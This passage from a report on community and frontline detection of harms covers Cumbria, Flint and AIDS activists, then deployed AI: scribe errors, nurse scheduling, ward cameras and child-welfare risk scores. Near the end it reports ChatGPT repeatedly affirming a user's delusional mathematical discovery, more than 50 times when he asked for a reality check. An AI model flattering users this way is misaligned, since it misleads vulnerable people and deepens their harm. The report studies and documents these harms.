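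The scheme earned trust partly because people could check it. Inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none over the limit, so the readings from live sheep were evidently good enough. A farm could leave the scheme after a survey in summer, when levels were highest, that measured every sheep within 24 hours of its coming off the hill. According to Nisbet, farmers widely accepted these surveys, and taking part in the measurements gave them back some dignity and control. Farmers also came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they did not know, but they never regained their trust in central government. Nisbet is a radiation scientist who worked on alternatives to the restrictions, and so is not a detached observer, but does call the government's first response flawed.

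The restrictions ended because the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over from the ministry, changed its measure, not because every sheep had passed. Instead of checking whether each animal was above 1,000 becquerels, the agency assessed how much radiation people would receive from eating the lamb. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 put the yearly dose for the most exposed people at no more than 0.21 millisieverts, against a reference level of 1. Until then, officials had kept the 1986 limit for two decades without questioning it. Farmers had spent years asking how long the controls would last, and the answer depended on the choice of measure as well as on the caesium.

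### How Flint's lead figure passed

In April 2014, the city of Flint stopped buying water from Detroit and began using the Flint River, to save about $5 million over two years. River water corrodes pipes, and the city did not add the chemicals that prevent this. *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* (Langkjær-Bain, 2017) describes what followed in the home of LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four. Her tap water turned orange, her family's hair fell out, and one of her young sons stopped growing.

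The orange colour came from iron. Lead doesn't colour water, so Walters could see that something was wrong but not what it was. A city employee tested the water and found 104 parts per billion of lead in one sample and 397 in another. Officials blamed the pipes in Walters's home, but those pipes were plastic.

Officials could also point to a citywide figure. American rules require a water supplier to sample homes at high risk of lead and calculate the 90th percentile, the value that nine-tenths of the samples do not exceed. If it is above 15 parts per billion, the supplier must warn the public and take action. The figure does not reflect how bad the worst homes are, so it would have been the same if Walters's result had been 10,000 instead of 104.

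Between January and June 2015, the city collected 71 samples, and their 90th percentile was almost 19. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the state then told the city to drop two samples. One was Walters's, at 104, and the other measured 20. The 90th percentile of the remaining 69 was 12, and the city passed.

The margin was one sample. The full set of 71 would have passed with seven samples above 15 (9.9 per cent) but failed with eight (11.3 per cent). It failed, so at least eight were above 15. Both dropped samples were above 15, and the remaining 69 could pass with at most six, so the full set must have had exactly eight. Dropping two left six, or 8.7 per cent.

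The state said it removed the sample from Walters's house because the house had a water filter and so did not qualify as a high-risk home, and the other because it came from a business. But a filter should reduce lead, which makes a high reading from that house more worrying. Officials also later admitted that they did not know which homes had lead pipes, so some of the low readings that helped the city pass may not have qualified either.

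The city's sampling method probably lowered the readings further. The city told residents to run the tap for five minutes, which can flush out lead, before leaving the water to stand overnight, and gave them narrow-necked bottles that they had to fill slowly. The size of the flushing effect is uncertain. When New York's schools stopped flushing before tests, nine times as many taps exceeded 15 parts per billion, but a Chicago study that compared sampling with and without flushing at the same sites found a difference that could have been due to chance. *Lead Astray*, by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, adds that the city should have retested the 100 homes from the previous round.

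### What the residents measured

Walters contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had investigated lead in Washington's water. Researchers and residents handed out 300 sampling kits and got 271 back. Forty-five of the samples, almost 17 per cent, had lead levels above 15 parts per billion. The 90th percentile was 26.8 parts per billion and the highest reading was 158. The residents expected officials to accuse them of tampering, so they had each householder seal and sign the kit.

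These samples came from volunteers, and people with bad water had more reason to volunteer, which would push the figure up. But the team couldn't seek out homes with lead pipes, as the official test was supposed to do, which would push it down. The 26.8 is therefore a rough estimate for the city as a whole. Still, the team found 45 homes above the level, compared with six in the city's official report, and bias in who volunteered would not change the results for those homes. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015.

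Flint's staff had measured lead in the city's sewage sludge every month for more than 25 years, and sludge collects the lead that plumbing releases. In *The Devastating Flint Water Crisis Wasn’t Even the City’s Worst Lead Exposure Event of That Decade* (Mother Jones, 2020), researchers report that these readings closely matched their own citywide water samples and were much more reliable than the official home tests. They also concluded that Flint had a worse episode of lead exposure than the water crisis in the same decade. Residents can easily miss such an episode if the water stays clear.

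Some later alarms in Flint were false. In early 2016, after the government had admitted the problem, newcomers warned of unprecedented dangers from bacteria and chloroform. The Virginia Tech team's *Citizen Science in Flint* (Flint Water Study, 2017) attributes these findings to flawed procedures. The team was involved in the dispute, but a tester for the environmental group Water Defense later conceded part of its criticism. In a statement on Flint Water Study's website, the tester regrets some of what they said in Flint and explains that they had never dealt with household plumbing before.

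Such claims may have done harm, though the evidence is weak. Siddhartha Roy and Edwards suggested that fear of bathing had helped spread shigellosis, a diarrhoeal infection that washing helps prevent. They cited a federal survey from early 2016 in which nearly 80 per cent of residents had changed how they bathed or showered. The journal then published an *Editor's Note* because a reader had questioned the clarity of the survey figures. Residents also had good reasons of their own to distrust the water, so it is hard to say how much of the change the newcomers caused.

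The residents' success with lead made it easier to believe anyone who contradicted the officials, but it was no evidence about chloroform.

### How AIDS activists learned the language of trials

In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS objected to the way researchers tested drugs. Many trials admitted only a narrow range of patients, barred participants from taking other medicines and gave some of them a placebo. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how activists without medical degrees came to influence these rules.

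The activists' case was partly moral, since a placebo might deprive a dying person of their last chance. But they also argued that the rules produced bad data. Participants who feared getting a placebo had their pills analysed, shared drugs or secretly took other treatments, so what they took did not match the trial's design. People with AIDS knew this from friends and their own experience, but researchers could not learn it from their records.

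To get researchers to listen, activists read journals and trial protocols, went to conferences and learned to discuss statistics and virology in the researchers' terms. They also joined an existing debate among trial specialists over whether to test drugs on carefully selected patients or on the more varied patients doctors actually treat. Some activists gained seats on the federal trial network's committees, and researchers began to admit a wider range of patients to trials and let more of them take other medicines.

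These activists had to study for years to be heard, which few sick people could manage. Epstein found that learning the science also set them apart from other activists. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) mentions the related objection that scientists let the activists in only after they had begun to sound, and perhaps think, like scientists. An organisation that listens only to people who use its technical language will hear from a small and unusual part of those affected.

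### Were the farmers the public, or experts?

By 2002, many sociologists were citing Cumbria as proof that the public should have a greater say in technical decisions. Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a narrower conclusion from such research, that people without formal qualifications can also have relevant knowledge. They thought it had not shown where public participation should stop, a question they call the "Problem of Extension".

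Collins and Evans argue that the sheep farmers were a small group of specialists, not lay people. Their knowledge took as long to acquire as a scientist's, although they had no certificate for it, and shopkeepers in the nearest town did not share it. Collins and Evans therefore reject "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and use "experience-based experts" instead.

They distinguish two kinds of expertise, apart from having none:

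- *Contributory expertise* is enough skill to do the work of a field and add to it. The farmers had it in hill farming, and the ministry's scientists had it in measuring radiation.
- *Interactional expertise* is enough command of a field's language to hold a useful conversation with its specialists, without being able to do their work. A sociologist may acquire it after long fieldwork among physicists.

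Two groups can combine their knowledge if just one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. The scientists could have learned enough about sheep to ask the farmers sensible questions and understand the answers, so the farmers did not have to learn radiochemistry. If neither group can do this, Collins and Evans suggest finding a translator both can follow. The AIDS activists did nearly all the learning, although the researchers had salaries and were in better health.

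Expertise is also separate from having a stake. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained an owner's right to be consulted, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge of sheep. Only the person who has a skill can exercise it, whereas a solicitor can represent someone else's interests.

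Their examples of too much participation are two crash tests from 1984 that viewers saw but lacked the knowledge to interpret. Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, on television. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said this proved that such transport was safe. Specialists noticed that the testers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, which removed two ways the crash could have done more damage. Later that year, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel meant to resist fire. It burned spectacularly and newspapers called the fuel a failure, but specialists judged the fire less severe than it looked and thought some passengers could have escaped.

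The same limit applies to scientists outside their own speciality, whom Collins and Evans place with the general public. The limit can also be wide enough to include ordinary users. Collins and Evans argue that people who use cars and personal computers have a form of contributory expertise, because whether a product works depends partly on how people use it. That description fits a chatbot with millions of users better than it fits a radiation survey.

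One weakness is that experts are much easier to identify once a dispute is over. Collins and Evans admit this, but reply that governments have to decide sooner and need a way to choose whom to ask. Their test is relevant experience, which can be hard to judge. They credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, but the farmers had no readings from the fells before 1986, so they had almost no experience of the radioactivity.

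### Who decides what the question is?

Wynne did not accept this account of the farmers' case. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), a reply to another critic, he complains that Collins and Evans mistook a dispute about what matters for one about who knows more. When people reject an expert's answer, they often think the expert is answering the wrong question.

In Cumbria, officials asked when the caesium would fall below 1,000 becquerels. The farmers wanted to know that too, but they also asked why nobody had measured the fells after 1957, who would pay for the lost lambs, and why no one would admit a mistake. Better data on peat would not have answered these other questions. Wynne sees the same pattern in disputes over genetically modified crops, which governments treated purely as a matter of scientific risk, so that any other objection looked like ignorance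 of the science.

Collins and Evans accept that citizens have such concerns, but assign them to the political side of a decision, which they keep separate from the technical side. Wynne answers that officials have usually chosen the question before the technical work begins, and then present that choice as part of the science. He says he claimed that publics "know better than you think they do", never that they know better than scientists. Every citizen is entitled to help decide what the issue is, but this does not qualify everyone to estimate the chance of a reactor accident.

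Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the use of science in law and policy, also replied to Collins and Evans, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). Her work likewise treats the framing of a problem as something the public may contest. Her *Technologies of Humility* proposes that governments examine four things that predictions of risk tend to neglect: how they have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, how gains and losses are distributed, and what people can learn from experience. In a later essay, she asks for more attention to dissenting and minority views when governments frame a question.

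The two sides are partly answering different questions. Collins and Evans ask who can help establish whether a claim is true, while Wynne and Jasanoff ask who may say that it is the wrong claim to test. The end of the sheep restrictions supports Wynne and Jasanoff on one point, because changing the measure from becquerels to dose changed the decision. But specialists made that change, after consulting the farmers and the meat trade. Wynne would also let every citizen contest the question, but somebody still has to settle it when citizens disagree. He advises negotiating and giving reasons for any exclusion, but does not say when to stop negotiating.

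### Whose report counts on what

Both positions suggest that an organisation receiving reports about an AI system should judge each claim in a report separately, since the same person can be an authority on one and a poor guide to another. The nurse who found fixed doses in the AI scribe's notes can say with authority that a note is wrong and that the ward has no time to check every draft. On Collins and Evans's view, the nurse's opinion on these points deserves more weight than that of an engineer who has never worked on a ward, whatever the engineer's degrees. If the nurse adds that last month's software update caused the errors, that claim is more like the farmer's theory about the steam. It may be a good lead, but someone has to test it against the system's records. The nurse also cannot tell from one ward how common the errors are elsewhere.

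A patient might also object to having the consultation recorded at all, or ask why the clinic spent the time saved on extra appointments instead of longer ones. The patient needs no expertise to raise either point, and a lower error rate would not answer them. Under Wynne's and Jasanoff's argument, the clinic should treat them as challenges to its goals and would be wrong to dismiss them as a user's misunderstanding of the product.

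Collins and Evans's test is useful when an organisation weighs evidence, but would do damage if it decided who could report. When the water turned orange, Walters had no expertise in water chemistry and could not have named the contaminant. She learned the science afterwards because officials would not act on the visible discolouration.

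## What have workers, patients and users noticed about deployed AI?

Doctors have noticed wrong drug doses in notes drafted by an AI scribe, and nurses have complained of work schedules that don't reflect their requests. Psychiatric patients have objected to cameras in their bedrooms, child welfare workers have gone against faulty risk scores, and families have watched relatives develop delusions while talking to a chatbot. We can compare these cases by asking what people noticed, who they were, what the operator's own figures showed, and how far anyone has confirmed the claim.

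The cases differ most on the last question. In the child welfare case, researchers could later calculate the scores that workers should have seen. In the nurse scheduling case, the only evidence is testimony from one side and statements from the company on the other.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what doctors in a large American hospital system wrote about the scribes they used. Their situation closely resembles that of the hypothetical clinic whose scribe gets decreasing steroid doses wrong. Jessica Dai also led the proposal for aggregated individual reporting, which this study tries on real reports.

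The main scribe in the study is made by Abridge, and its app has a box where doctors can comment on the note for a particular visit. Between June 2024 and early October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe for 50,123 outpatient visits. Of these doctors, 55 left a total of 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred visits.

To sort the comments, the researchers used software that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups comments with similar numbers. They removed the groups unrelated to safety, such as praise, and ran the software again on the remaining 390 comments. People then read and named the groups. This reading was important because the first run had labelled 148 comments, nearly a third of the material, as "noise" although they clearly contained safety concerns.

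| Subject of the comments | Number | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | Misspelt drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose over time |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | Misspelt names, wrong pronouns |
| History and treatment plan | 60 | Missing or invented diagnoses, repetition |
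| Long discussions | 59 | Risks and benefits of surgery left out |
| Who said what | 37 | A patient's history confused with a caregiver's |
| Formatting | 34 | Material in the wrong section |

The 390 comments describe problems ranging from nuisances, such as a paragraph in the wrong section, to errors that can injure someone, such as a wrong dose. The largest group is about medication and includes the same error the clinic nurse found, a note that fails to explain how to taper a drug.

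A few doctors wrote most of the comments, and one submitted 151. The researchers therefore tried keeping no more than ten safety-related comments from each doctor. This affected only five doctors but reduced the total from 390 to 101, so those five must have written about 340. Medication complaints made up 21 of the remaining 101 comments, a slightly larger share than before, which suggests that they did not depend on the doctors who commented most.

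The sleep group is less informative because it seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented a great deal. Limiting each doctor to ten comments left thirteen sleep comments, so at least three came from somebody else. That is far too few to show that the scribe does worse in sleep medicine than in other fields.

The hospital system had also surveyed users of several companies' scribes, and 279 doctors gave 428 written answers. Some praised the scribes for accurate notes that needed little editing and for letting them concentrate on the patient. Others described invented diagnoses, examination findings and drug recommendations, or said correcting the notes took a lot of work. Doctors in different specialties may have had different experiences, which an average rating would not show.

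Doctors left no comment on more than 99 per cent of visits, and 415 of the 470 never wrote one. Dai and colleagues point out that silence does not mean that a doctor had no concerns, because doctors may correct an error without reporting it. A low count of comments could therefore make the AI seem to work better than it does.

A doctor who was in the room is a good judge of whether a note matches the conversation, so there is little reason to doubt that errors of this kind happened. But the researchers did not compare the comments with recordings, and the comments do not establish how often errors occurred or that any patient was harmed. Doctors made 72 medication comments in 50,123 visits, or about one in 700, which would be the true error rate only if they had reported every error exactly once and made no mistakes themselves. The researchers describe their results as signals that safety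 problems exist, and ask for more data on how common and severe those problems are.

Brad Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, said in an interview that listening software has particular trouble in children's wards, where it must distinguish the patient from family members (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). This supports one of the smaller groups, the doctors' 37 comments describing the same confusion, although Goettl was speaking generally and did not measure the problem.

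### Nurses' complaints about Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, schedules many of its nurses with Timpani, a system it developed with the software company Palantir. According to HCA's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), the program takes in thousands of inputs, such as staff preferences, skills and scheduling rules, and runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit. HCA launched it at nine sites in 2023. By November 2026, more than 130 HCA hospitals were using it, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

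*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, brought much of the nurses' case to the public. Wells and Park listed the AI tools nurses use or encounter in a day, partly from focus groups, and examined three in depth, including the scheduling program Timpani. The report opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse based on several real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for anyone with the power to override the scheduling system, but still has to work a night shift she had asked not to work. Nurses who took part in the research said that Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, El Financiero reports.

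Other nurses and hospital workers have made similar complaints. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) describes ignored shift preferences and worries about staffing at several locations. The most detailed list comes from 1199SEIU, a union that was negotiating a contract with 19 HCA hospitals in Florida. Its *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026) reports that workers had lost paid leave, had their shifts changed so that they clashed with appointments, or had dropped off the schedule and lost wages. The union's negotiators read colleagues' text messages about Timpani aloud to management and submitted six pages of proposals about the tool.

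HCA Healthcare's own figures look very different. The company reported in April 2025 that nurses got the days off they requested 98 per cent of the time. It also says the system has saved nursing managers hundreds of hours. *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, a journal article by Schlosser, an HCA executive, describes a site where an AI tool cut scheduling to two or three hours per cycle.

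The nurses could be right even if the 98 per cent figure is correct. About 7,000 people used Timpani each day in April 2025. If each of them asked for two days off a month, a 98 per cent success rate would mean 280 refusals a month, and more as the system spread. The same units might also be refused repeatedly. The figure covers only requests for particular days off, so it may not reflect other problems, such as a nurse being given six shifts in a row or losing a shift and the pay for it.

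The two sides also disagree about who makes the decisions. In *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), National Nurses United accuses HCA of moving staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. The union says HCA hospitals refused to give it more information about the work with Palantir. HCA's spokesperson Nancy Lindell told 828newsNOW, a local news site in North Carolina, that nursing managers use the tool as a resource and that it "does not make scheduling decisions or use patient data". In HCA's own article, a nursing director likewise describes promising staff to review the schedules for errors.

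These accounts can be reconciled. A manager who approves a schedule proposed by a program has formally made the decision. But if managers approve nearly every schedule, or if nobody on the ward can change the result, a nurse will reasonably feel that the program decided. HCA could largely settle the disagreement by publishing how often managers change proposed schedules and who has permission to do so.

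Some of the testimony is also hard to trace to the system it criticises. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (2026) quotes Rebecca Speas, a heart nurse, who said Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" and overlooks nurses' specialised training. Lindell says Speas's hospital does not use Timpani. It does use HCA Inspire, and Speas said nurses see Timpani's name in it. National Nurses United treats the two as one product, while HCA describes Inspire as an app that contains Timpani's mobile version. So Speas may have been describing her own experience of the scheduler or repeating what nurses elsewhere had said.

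The complaints about Timpani are testimony that no outcome study has confirmed or refuted. Both unions were campaigning against HCA when they published their accounts, and HCA has a product and a reputation to protect. Still, complaints about ignored preferences come from two unions, a trade journalist and an independent research team. HCA introduced Timpani in waves, so it probably has the data for a fair test. It could compare runs of consecutive shifts, refused leave and the number of nurses per patient before and after each wave, using hospitals still waiting for the system as a control group.

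Such a study would not end the dispute. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that National Nurses United announced a protest in Tampa for 2 December 2026 to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir. The union objects partly to Palantir's work for immigration authorities and the military, an objection that better schedules would not address.

### Alerts and scores that do not fit the patient

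In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, half of the nurses who responded said their employer used algorithms to measure patients' *acuity*, meaning how sick or fragile they are and how many hours of nursing they will need. Of the nurses whose employers did, 69 per cent said the computer's measurement did not match their own assessment. The union says this is because the software overlooks patients' emotional and educational needs and relies on records that nurses on a short-staffed ward cannot keep up to date.

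A hospital could check the second half of that explanation. If nurses fall behind with their records when they are busiest, the software would tend to underestimate the work on the wards that need help most. But the 69 per cent shows only that nurses disagree with the software, and a union's survey may attract members who already dislike the system. To find out who is right, a hospital would have to compare both assessments with what later happened to the patients.

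False alarms are a more familiar complaint. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, said in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that there were so many it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate. The article mentions systems flagging a bowel movement as an emergency. A dashboard that counted only the emergencies an alert had caught would not show how false alarms take nurses' attention away from everything else.

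An alert can also correctly identify one danger but prompt treatment that creates another. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse. He was helping in an emergency department when the computer flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The usual treatment includes a large dose of intravenous fluid, which Hart objected to because the woman was on dialysis. She may be the patient in the AI Incident Database's Incident 1374, in which case the two accounts should count as one.

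Some nurses see value in such tools. Goettl worries that companies build them without nurses' input, but is enthusiastic about software that spots sepsis early. A patient's heart rate might rise from 87 to 92, then 107 and 125 over six hours. The last reading would alarm anyone, but software can detect the trend earlier and combine it with a slight fever and an old infection that the patient forgot to mention. A nurse can see what the software missed in a particular patient, but judging whether the alerts save more people than they endanger requires data from many patients.

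Kaiser Permanente's call centre nurses, who advise patients by phone without seeing them, told The Markup that workplace surveillance and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026). If they are right, the company's dashboard would show a shorter average call as an improvement even when a nurse had cut short a caller who needed more time.

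### Patients and the cameras in their bedrooms

Oxevision is a monitoring system that many mental health wards in England have installed in patients' bedrooms. An infrared-sensitive camera on the wall films the room, and software estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate from the video. The system can also alert staff when someone leaves the bed or spends a long time in the bathroom. It is meant to let staff check on a sleeping patient without opening the door and reach someone in danger sooner. Oxevision is another of the three tools that Wells and Park examined in depth.

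Patients noticed problems that the camera's pulse readings could not show. Some said staff had not properly explained the camera or asked for their consent, and that they could not get it switched off. Being watched in bed particularly distressed people who had survived abuse, or whose illness already made them believe someone was spying on them. Patients also feared that staff would look at a screen instead of coming to talk to them. Former patients organised a campaign, Stop Oxevision, which collected these accounts and pressed the health service to withdraw the system.

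The figures in the system's favour measured other things. *Reducing falls in dementia inpatients using vision-based technology* (Wright and Singh, 2022) found that falls at night roughly halved after a dementia unit installed the system. If that result holds up, the benefit is important, because a fall can kill a frail patient. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the ward could have contributed, and frail dementia patients are a different group from the younger patients who often led the objections.

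Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance in mental health wards, including staff body-worn cameras and systems like Oxevision. They found too little evidence to conclude that the technology made wards safer or cheaper. Half the studies were low quality, and researchers declared a conflict of interest in nine.

In February 2025, NHS England, which then ran the health service, responded with national principles for digital technology on mental health wards. It stressed consent, privacy and human rights, and told hospitals to consider each patient individually instead of applying the technology to everyone. NHS England did not impose the ban that campaigners wanted, but it accepted that their concerns were legitimate.

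The patients' claims differ in what evidence they need. Hospital records could show whether staff had asked for consent, and a survey, preferably not run by the manufacturer, could show how many patients the cameras distress. The objection to having a camera in one's bedroom at all needs no confirmation, because it is not a prediction. A hospital has to weigh that objection against the falls and suicides the system might prevent, and figures on falls do not show how much weight the objection should get.

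### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

An older case from child welfare gives the clearest evidence that frontline workers can tell when software is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether to *screen in* a call, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them by using county records on the people involved to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Calls with the highest scores were screened in by default, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen one out.

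For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some incorrect data, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They used the records to calculate the score that the tool would have shown with the right data. They then compared calls for which workers had seen the same score, which was right for some families and wrong for others. If workers had followed the displayed score alone, they would have treated the two kinds of call alike.

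Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. They did not have to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the caller's account and could look through the family's history themselves, so a low score must sometimes have looked implausible given what they had just learned.

The county had no figure that would have shown this at the time, because the pattern is visible only with the corrected scores. A count of overrides might have made the workers look uncooperative. If the county had looked at where overrides clustered and asked workers for their reasons, it might have found the fault sooner, though the study did not test that.

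The case is unusually well confirmed because there was a correct score to compare with. "Correct" here means only that the tool should have displayed that score, not that the child was in the danger it implied. Workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but they still followed some of them.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same hotline, suggests that workers corrected more than technical faults. Over the four years of decisions analysed, the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the tool alone. With workers making the decisions, it was 9 per cent. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the tool could not take into account. A smaller gap does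 not prove that each decision was better, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear.

### When professionals accept faulty advice

Experiments in medicine have found much more deference to software. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

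Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found a smaller effect with 457 hospital clinicians. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by about 11 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on was meant to expose the bias, but it did not help them much.

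The call workers probably did better than the radiologists partly because they had information the software lacked. The radiologists had only the same image as the supposed AI. The call workers also had a real family to consider, while participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer. These explanations are guesses, since no study has given both groups the same test, but they fit the other cases. Doctors could correct the scribe because they had been in the room, and Hart could question the sepsis alert because he had looked at the patient.

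Frontline workers who can see the case for themselves are likely to detect more harm than those who only review the system's output. Those reviewers may approve a bad recommendation and then sincerely report that nothing was wrong. Workers also need the authority to act on what they see. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for reclaiming welfare payments, often lacked that authority.

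### Families and the chatbot delusions

People close to chatbot users, rather than the users themselves, often noticed the harm. In late April 2025, someone on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT described a partner who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing the secrets of the universe. Others replied with similar stories about husbands, wives and friends, and reporters at Rolling Stone followed them up in early May. Typically, a person spent more and more hours with the chatbot, came to believe in a spiritual mission or a great discovery, and withdrew from anyone who doubted it, while the chatbot kept agreeing.

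Etienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had gone through such a crisis, founded a support group called the Human Line Project in 2025. The group connected families and collected their accounts, creating an informal record of cases when no company had published a count.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous uses. The New York Times examined his full chat history and found that he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it had reassured him each time. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

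Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran part of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They marked more than 85 per cent of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages as showing unwavering agreement with the user. OpenAI and its partners had released the classifiers in March 2025, before Brooks's crisis began, so a way to measure this behaviour already existed. It is unclear whether OpenAI was using it on ordinary conversations at the time.

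In October 2025, about six months after the Reddit thread, OpenAI published its first estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It put the figure at about 0.07 per cent in a typical week. ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 people. The families had given OpenAI a reason to search for these signs, but they could not have made the estimate themselves because only the company could search everyone's conversations.

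The estimate confirms that many people in serious trouble were using ChatGPT, but it does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. People developed psychosis and mania long before chatbots, and someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness can cause heavy use as well as result from it. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, most often by strengthening delusions. The clinicians who wrote these notes had not been asked to look for chatbot use, so they probably missed cases, and the notes cannot prove that chatbots caused the harm.

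Public forums remain a large source of such accounts, and a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues used three years of posts on r/ChatGPT. Posts have advantages over a complaint form because they are dated, they are in the user's own words, and a relative without an OpenAI account can write one. But people who post on Reddit are not representative of ChatGPT's users, a popular thread can prompt others to reinterpret their own experience, and readers can seldom check whether a story is true. Brooks's case could be checked because he shared the whole conversation, which few people in his position would want to do.

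## How often are alarms from communities right, and what do they miss?

To learn how often alarms from communities are right, we need cases in which somebody counted the false alarms too, not just famous successes such as those in Flint and Cumbria. Researchers have counted false alarms about disease outbreaks and suspected cancer clusters, and have checked local people's observations of wildlife and corruption against independent measurements.

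A detection method's *sensitivity* is the share of real harms it catches, and its *positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose the clinic's AI scribe writes 40 wrong doses in a year. Staff report 12 notes, and a check against the recordings shows that nine have the wrong dose. The staff's sensitivity is 9 out of 40, or 23 per cent, and their positive predictive value is 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent.

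The clinic can find the second figure by checking the 12 reports. To find the first, sensitivity, it would have to know about the 31 errors that nobody reported, so that figure is usually unknown. The Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone is an exception because a separate system was counting the same cases.

### Ebola alerts in Sierra Leone

In late 2014, Sierra Leone's health authorities were finding many people with Ebola only after they had died, so aid organisations and the government trained villagers to look for possible cases in their own communities. By September 2015 there were 7,416 of these community health monitors in nine of the country's 14 districts. Each had a mobile phone and a list of six events to report, such as a sick traveller, a sick health worker or an unsafe burial, plus an "other" category for anything else unusual. A supervisor with a motorcycle looked into each alert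 and decided whether to pass it on to the district's Ebola centre.

*Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues, 2016) reports that community monitors raised 12,126 alerts in seven months. Only 287 of the people concerned met the official definition of a suspected, probable or confirmed case, and 16 of those had Ebola. The positive predictive value was therefore 6 per cent among people who met the definition, and about one in 760 among all alerts.

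The health ministry recorded 53 confirmed cases in the same districts over the same period, so the monitors' sensitivity was 30 per cent (16 of 53). The true figure could be lower, because the ministry's count excludes any cases that nobody found. It could be a little higher, because the monitors' count excludes three patients they reported while working a second job as contact tracers.

The monitors missed 70 per cent of cases and raised 17 false suspicions for each real one, but the low positive predictive value was partly due to how little Ebola was left. If there had been 530 cases instead of 53, and the monitors had caught the same share while raising the same 271 false suspicions, they would have found 160 cases. The positive predictive value would then have been 37 per cent, although the monitors were no better at their job. Positive predictive value falls in the same way for any rare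 harm, so a low figure does not by itself show that the people reporting are careless.

A missed case could also do far more harm than a false suspicion, because it could start a new chain of infections, while a false suspicion meant isolating and testing someone who was well or had another illness. The most dangerous cases were people with no known link to another patient, because no contact tracer was following them. Kambia district had six such cases during six weeks of close study. The monitors found four within one to three days of the first symptoms, and the rest of the system found the other two after five and seven days. Six cases are too few to prove that the monitors were faster, as Ratnayake and colleagues acknowledge.

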